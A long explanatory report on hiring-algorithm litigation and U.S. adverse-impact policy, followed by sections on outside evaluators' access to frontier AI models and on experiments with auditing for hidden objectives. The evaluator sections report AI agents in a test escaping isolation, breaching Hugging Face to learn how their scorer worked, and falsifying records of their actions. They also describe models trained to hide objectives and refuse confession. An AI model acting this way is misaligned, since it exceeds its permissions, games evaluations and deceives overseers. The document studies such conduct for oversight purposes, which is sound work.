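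## 2023 to 2026: lawsuits over hiring algorithms and the withdrawal of federal guidelines

New Yorkers who apply for a job can read any audit the employer has posted, but they have no right to the records behind it. People who sue can demand records through discovery. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use, has become the main test of how far that right extends to hiring algorithms. Since he filed it, the federal government has turned against adverse impact, the legal theory on which most of the suit rests.

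### Mobley's claims

Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California. Workday replied that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint for lack of detail, but on July 12, 2024 she let much of his second complaint proceed. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a vendor can now be liable as the agent of employers that delegate screening to it. Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

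At that stage Mobley had little evidence except his rejections. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin relied on their number and timing, since he had received rejection emails outside business hours and within an hour of applying. She thought this made it plausible that software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications.

The number of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that employers received about 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had an independent one-in-13 chance, only about one person in 3,000 would get no offer from 100 applications. But the chances are not independent when the same person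 applies each time. Either a biased algorithm or a résumé that employers found weak for their own reasons could lead to 100 rejections.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over can join by signing up. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that she found the applicants "alike in the central way that matters" because Workday's system had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them all. The decision was preliminary, with a low standard of proof. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

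The age claim is also legally risky because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring adverse-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

In another ruling, in June 2026, the judge let applicants pursue a claim that Workday's software can screen out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). To prove this, the applicants would need to learn whether the software uses such gaps and how much they affect a score.

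### Who has the records

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler has decided most of the disputes over documents. Lin decided the one about customers' names.

| What the applicants wanted | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Race, age and similar data for the people in Workday's bias evaluations | Denied, May 2025 | Workday told the court that none existed |
| Documents on how Workday developed its services and how customers use them | No ruling, May 2025 | The two sides disagreed about whether they had tried to settle the matter first |
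| A list of customers using tools from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024 | Granted, July 2025 | Applicants whom those tools scored could join the collective |
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Denied, May 2026 | Attorney-client privilege |
| Customers' records of applicants | Denied, May 2026 | Workday did not legally control them |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Granted, May 2026 | Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring |

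The second row is the closest to a request for features and training data, and Beeler's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025) left it undecided. Workday objected that releasing even its customer list could hurt its customers and its competitive position. HR Dive reports that Lin had the company provide the list on the condition that it go to an administrator.

The ruling on bias tests may affect other companies most. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications about legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them. The applicants argued that test data and code are facts, and that data scientists had written the code. Beeler relied on an older case under which raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyze it can be. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Workday's in-house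 counsel declared that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that no regulator had received the results. Lin upheld the ruling on June 24, 2026.

The applicants had asked for the code that Workday used to test a product for bias, not the product's own code. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, therefore exaggerates in describing this material as the heart of Workday's algorithmic method. The tests could still have shown what the company knew. Beeler agreed that they were relevant, as Favro points out in *AI Governance*, but she doubted that they were the best evidence of adverse impact.

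Because Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", the applicants argued that it could not then keep the tests secret. Beeler disagreed, because referring to the tests outside court does not waive the privilege (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday could still waive it by citing good results in its defense. For now, the applicants cannot check how Workday does the bias testing it tells customers about.

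The law firm Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done for regulators. If they do, outsiders will see the tests designed to satisfy a rule, while the more thorough ones may stay with the lawyers. The firm concedes that laws requiring routine audits weaken a claim of privilege, since a company that has to run a test can hardly argue that it did so only for legal advice. New York City's audits are limited, but companies cannot claim privilege over the ratios they publish.

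Customers' applicant records are a different problem, because they exist and nobody has claimed they are privileged. Workday's contracts state that customers own their data, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling almost entirely to that wording. The applicants had already subpoenaed some customers, some of whom told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out. The applicants can still pursue employers one at a time, but because of the contract wording, they may need hundreds of requests instead of one.

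### An age case without ages

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify class actions, which would cover other applicants without requiring them to sign up. They allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases, which Workday denies. They also point to Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, as a possible sign of his race. An auditor with black-box access could test this idea by changing the college and comparing scores. Testing the allegation about training would require the training data, or at least a description of where it came from.

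On November 10, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective into individual cases. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery contained no ages, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections.

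These are serious gaps, though Workday's contracts helped create some of them. Workday's argument from the applicants' declarations is weaker. The applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not, but they joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would look alike even if the tools were biased. When only one application in 13 leads to an offer, a tool could halve older applicants' chances and most of them would notice nothing unusual.

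A better comparison would use all applicants. An analyst could take employers that started using a tool, measure how older and younger applicants fared before and after, and compare the change with employers that never used it. This would require ages, dates and outcomes for each applicant, but not the model's weights. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Eightfold and the right to see one's own file

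In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court. Eightfold makes software that scores how well applicants match a job. They argue that its reports on applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks for jobs. This claim does not require them to show discrimination.

If they are right, an employer would have to get an applicant's permission before ordering a report and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also ask Eightfold for their files and dispute mistakes. The company denies collecting data from social media and says it uses what applicants and employers supply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that interprets the Act, said in 2024 that such hiring scores can be consumer reports, but withdrew that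 guidance in 2025.

This kind of access would help someone whose file lists the wrong degree or omits a job. It would not reveal an impact ratio or show whether the scores predict performance. It may not reveal the score either, because the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the files people can request. An applicant might still see the score in the copy the employer must provide before a rejection.

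### The federal withdrawal

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC's 2024 brief supporting Mobley cited the agency's own guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software, which the agency later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing adverse-impact law. The order ended less litigation than one might expect because the EEOC had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes.

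In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's adverse-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 that they were not. The personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. By October the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines had reached the White House for review, but the rescission was not yet final because that review comes before publication.

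The Office starts from the principle that the government may not pressure private employers to make decisions by race. It argues that nearly every job requirement has an adverse impact on some group, so employers who can be liable for unequal results will be tempted to balance them by race. Its example is New Haven, which discarded its firefighters' exam results. To avoid striking down the law, the Office reads it as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination.

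Its limits on liability follow from that purpose. An employer that uses a plausible test probably wants good workers, so a disparity alone is weak evidence of its motives, and the Office presumes that tests are job-related. Suspicion is reasonable if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that costs no more, but a higher cost gives it an innocent reason to refuse. Challengers must also allege specific facts about causation when they file suit and prove that the test itself caused the disparity.

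The Office finds the Guidelines incompatible with all this. It counts 34 essential requirements for documenting a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also doubts that the exemption for procedures without adverse impact helps much, because an employer has to count people by race or sex to find out whether the exemption applies.

### Replies to the opinion

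New Haven is an awkward example for the Office, because the city never requested the technical report that might have justified its exam. An employer that can justify a test has less need to balance its numbers. The argument about pressure is therefore stronger against expensive validation than against validation itself, and strongest for a small employer that cannot afford a study.

*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the presumption. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's requirements of both kinds. The Office answers that the company's history of segregation made intentional discrimination a serious risk. That is a fair description of the company, but the Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

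The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, a requirement that would mean little if courts presumed job-relatedness. The Office relies partly on *Wards Cove* for its rule that an alternative must be equally effective. But the Act tells courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office also cites Justice O'Connor's earlier opinion in *Watson*, which lacked a majority on this point.

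Charlotte Burrows, the former EEOC chair, kept to the older standard of job-relatedness after the opinion. Crowell & Moring noted that the opinion lacks the force of law. It guides the EEOC and other executive agencies but does not bind judges, states or private citizens who sue. Title VII stays as it is unless Congress amends it or the courts strike it down.

The Office may still be right about what the Supreme Court will do. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the justices limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office extends that reasoning to employment, though the Court has not. The Office also quotes a 2024 decision that an agency's reading of a statute is permissible only if it is the best one. That principle weakens the Guidelines, but it gives judges no more reason to defer to the Justice Department.

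### What happens to validation studies

If courts accept the presumption, an employer could defend a résumé scorer by explaining why work history plausibly matters. A validation study would add little to that defense and could damage it by revealing a weak correlation. Some employers would still run studies to learn whether a product works, but they would have a reason to run fewer, or to have lawyers direct the work and claim privilege over the results.

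Challengers could ask for any existing study to rebut the presumption. But they would first have to reach discovery, which under the Office's reading means alleging facts about what a particular tool did to a group of applicants. Mobley had only his own rejections when he filed. Three years later, his lawyers still had not obtained data on applicants' ages.

The opinion covers only Title VII, and a footnote expressly excludes age claims, so it does not apply to the collective of 15,000 people. But under the age law an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity and rarely requires a full validation study. Disability law, the basis of the *Kronos* dispute, preserves more of the old incentive to run validation studies, which remain useful for disability claims, including the one about employment gaps in Mobley's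 case.

### State rules

States can keep their own adverse-impact laws regardless of what federal agencies do, and some have added rules on AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and required them to tell applicants when they use AI. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Neither rule gives outsiders access to a validation study. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included impact assessments for hiring systems, but in 2025 it postponed the law's effective date.

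California's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, do more for access. Employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, including data used to customize a system for a particular employer. If a rejected applicant sues two years later, the records should therefore still exist, unlike Leon Myart's answer sheet. The rules may also apply to people in other states, because Lin has let claims against Workday proceed under California law based on the allegation that the company took part in discrimination from its California headquarters.

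The regulations also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to whether an employer discriminated. An employer that has tested its software can cite the results in its defense, but after the ruling on Workday's tests, it would probably have to let the other side examine the underlying data.

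## 2023 to 2026: the access that frontier model evaluators receive

Derek Mobley's lawyers can ask a judge to make Workday produce records, even if the judge often refuses. Outside evaluators of frontier AI models usually cannot ask a court for access, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. In the early years that often meant a nearly finished model shortly before its release. By late 2026 a few evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access to training records, but both companies could still redact parts of what the evaluators published.

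### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints of its models, which are copies saved partway through training, since GPT-4 in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. Its assessors included the American and British AI safety institutes; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. For GPT-5, outside teams tested whether the model could hack, plan laboratory work, deceive its overseers and carry out long tasks alone.

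Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint miss a lot. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place it runs the model. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the first two points hold regardless of who makes them.

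### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

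The levels are separate from the distinction between black-box and white-box access. An auditor could inspect every weight of a model and still have only the company's word that customers use that model. To make auditors rely less on what the company tells them, Brundage and colleagues want them to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff, as far as the scope of the audit requires. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all evaluate AI models.

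Some evaluators had already seen more than a finished model. In October 2025, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees to review a pilot risk report by Anthropic. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public report after the companies had approved what it could disclose.

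Evaluators could publish unwelcome conclusions on such terms. METR (2026) wrote in May that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The section relied partly on a survey about how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. The Supreme Court found similar kinds of flaws in Joseph Tiffin's study of the Albemarle mill. METR could find the survey's flaws because it had the details of the method as well as the result.

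### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

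1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what had happened, but they could give readers little help in judging whether it would happen again.

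The evaluators received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could give the model the same task with different instructions to see whether its behavior changed.

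The later visits produced much better evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss agents that saw the messages and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board at all. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also learned that a label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

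Agents had falsified a record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Because most transcripts were far too long to read, they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI had to turn off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters before the model could do this work properly.

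METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not public. Their private report to the company contained over 100 raw snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 publicly, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that, apart from this limit and any redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

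The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. A subpoena would remove some of that pressure, because the EEOC does not need a company to invite it back.

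### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The stated aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

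Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR is fairly well placed to meet this condition, since it turns down payment for such assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Two sets of reviews of Anthropic, published about two weeks apart, show what the new terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked their review, but it made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on far more access, and Anthropic could not block it, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most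 informative.

The newer agreement did let METR tell readers how much was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it freely shared its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But the assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so evidence that would persuade a skeptical reader is likely to include details that a competitor would want.

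METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

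The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, but readers could not have known from it how close the figure was to two, or that the company was unsure whether it was above or below two. METR could report this because it had read both versions.

METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might well reach a different conclusion, as the National Academy committee did when it re-examined John Hunter's data on the General Aptitude Test Battery. Because the evidence is redacted, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can re-examine it.

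Cotra (2026) raised this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, three weeks before Anthropic's announcement. She argues that the science does not yet support auditing AI companies. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot criticize the reasoning or develop better standards from it.

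Brundage and colleagues put more trust in the expert intermediary. They accept that companies have legitimate secrets, and they would show the public a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. That works in financial auditing, where auditors apply established rules. Cotra's objection is stronger for questions such as research speed-up, about which METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves very uncertain, than for factual questions such as whether a monitoring system was switched on.

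### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors, each with a defined task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of what most of them may see. Apollo Research published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

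| Assessor | Task | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | An assessment whose priorities METR sets within the agreed limits |
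| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests (six weeks) | Those internal tests, on site | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and the training process rewards it for success.)

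Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and say which questions it could not assess.

A separate rule covers conversations with employees. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo Research could publish that only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo Research established it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo Research could report the refusal. The rule protects the company from gossip and mistakes. It also makes access to records more important, because without the logs Apollo Research could not publish the fact if OpenAI declined to attest to it.

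These arrangements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge, though he considers the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. An evaluator limited to a list of approved materials can find problems only in those materials, whereas one with an employee's access can come across problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. METR can at least choose what to look for within its training run.

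Goodfire's role is the hardest to call an independent audit, because its main audience is inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that it values its independence. Goodfire is the only assessor whose task centers on model internals, so the assessor with the deepest technical access in the pilot has the weakest duty to inform the public. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and delays before publication.

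METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to the second level of Brundage and colleagues' scale than earlier reviews did, because the evaluators can look for evidence instead of waiting for the company to select it. OpenAI's pilot moves partway in that direction. Neither provides the assurance of the top level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. A repeatable test would help with the redaction problem, since a second evaluator could run it without relying on the first one's judgment.

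### Why companies limit access

AI companies have broadly the same worries as Detroit Edison and Kronos, and some additional ones. A company can't take back stolen model weights, just as it can't take back a leaked test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists trade secrets and personal information among the things a company may expose. Even black-box access carries some risk, because researchers have used it to extract training data, work out characteristics of a hidden model and train a cheaper imitation from its answers. Anthropic adds that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

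Such material can also leak from an evaluator. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

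METR already had six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) explained in February that, at the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Other protections resemble those that courts accepted for hiring tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest letting an AI system summarize documents too sensitive to share, although the Hugging Face investigators' trouble with AI analysis is a reason for caution.

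The reasons for secrecy are stronger for some kinds of material than for others. The risk of theft is a strong reason to keep weights on the company's own computers, but it does not explain why an evaluator should not examine them on the premises. User privacy justifies removing names from conversation logs. Neither reason applies to a company's test results or the minutes of a decision to release a model, which the company is more likely to withhold to protect commercial secrets or avoid embarrassment. Apollo Research's contract does not allow redactions to avoid embarrassment, but if OpenAI calls a finding confidential, readers have to trust that Apollo Research judged the claim correctly.

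### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI gave these evaluators access voluntarily. Both have endorsed a White House accord under which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but evaluators cannot enforce that pledge.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It gives outside auditors no right of access. The law did not require a report even when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues explain that it defines a critical incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

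New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties much like California's, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Publishing a framework and reporting an incident inform the public and the state, but they do not let an evaluator check either document against the company's records.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. How much a developer must show its auditor will matter more than the requirement to be audited. New York City required independent audits of hiring tools, but auditors there often could not get data from vendors because the law gave them no way to demand it.

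The European Union has the strongest powers of inspection. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts would be in roughly the EEOC's position in *Kronos*, with a public authority backing their requests. An evaluator such as METR has no such right when it requests access on its own.

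The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to that. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' chains of thought and to versions with the fewest safeguards. The code is voluntary, and the promise has exceptions, including one for models that resemble others already shown to be safe. The promise also applies only to released models, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an internal one.

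Goyal and colleagues note that proposed U.S. federal legislation would impose audit requirements on frontier companies. Until Congress passes such a law, an American evaluator who wants training data or internal test results generally has to negotiate for them.

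## 2019 to 2026: experiments on how much access an audit needs

An evaluator negotiating for access needs to know which kinds would change the findings. For years people argued about this with little experimental evidence. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite. At the time, the known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access.

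They match each auditing technique to the access it requires. With a model's gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would alter the output, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing a system's parts separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model has learned to refuse or because a separate filter blocks the reply. An auditor who sees only the refusal cannot tell how the model would behave without the filter.

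"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also describes a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. That would address the worry about theft, but not the one about trade secrets.

Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques but did not run the same audit at several levels of access. Cen and Alur suggested determining the access needed case by case, by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a résumé scorer treats men and women alike, and sets a tolerable rate of wrongly rejecting it. The access needed then depends on how much evidence the test requires. Measuring how much access is needed takes experiments in which the researchers already know the right answer.

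### Fairwashing

An audited company may also tamper with the evidence. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when the aim is to make a biased system look fair. Goyal and colleagues cite an early paper on the problem, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara's *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), which is about the choice of records.

Suppose a scorer passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.50. The employer gives the auditor records of 50 men, 30 of whom passed, and 50 women, 28 of whom passed. The ratio in this sample is 0.93. Every record is genuine, so checking the records would not reveal that the sample is skewed. The auditor would need the full list of applicants or the right to draw the sample, and New York City's law guarantees neither.

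Letting the auditor query the system directly removes that opportunity but creates another, because the company can return the system's answer to a different input.

### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues directly tested how access affects an audit. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and receive replies through an API did not.

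Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill and luck. If access had made no difference and exactly one team had failed, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the API team.

The successful team also had both the model's weights and its training data. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, treats analysis of training data as a separate method from inspection of a model's internals. An auditor can search and cluster the training text to trace a suspicious behavior to its source without looking at the weights. The game therefore supports giving auditors more than an API, but it doesn't show whether a company should hand over the weights or the data. Testing that would require giving some teams only the weights and others only the data.

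*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran far more trials by using an AI agent as the investigator. Although Marks is a co-author, the study is a successor to the game rather than a replication, because it used different models, hidden behaviors and investigators. The agent also never received the training data.

The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country. They trained some versions on sample conversations showing the behavior and others on documents describing it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its behavior. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

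The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised that to 58.0% and needed no access to internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The technique gave no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself.

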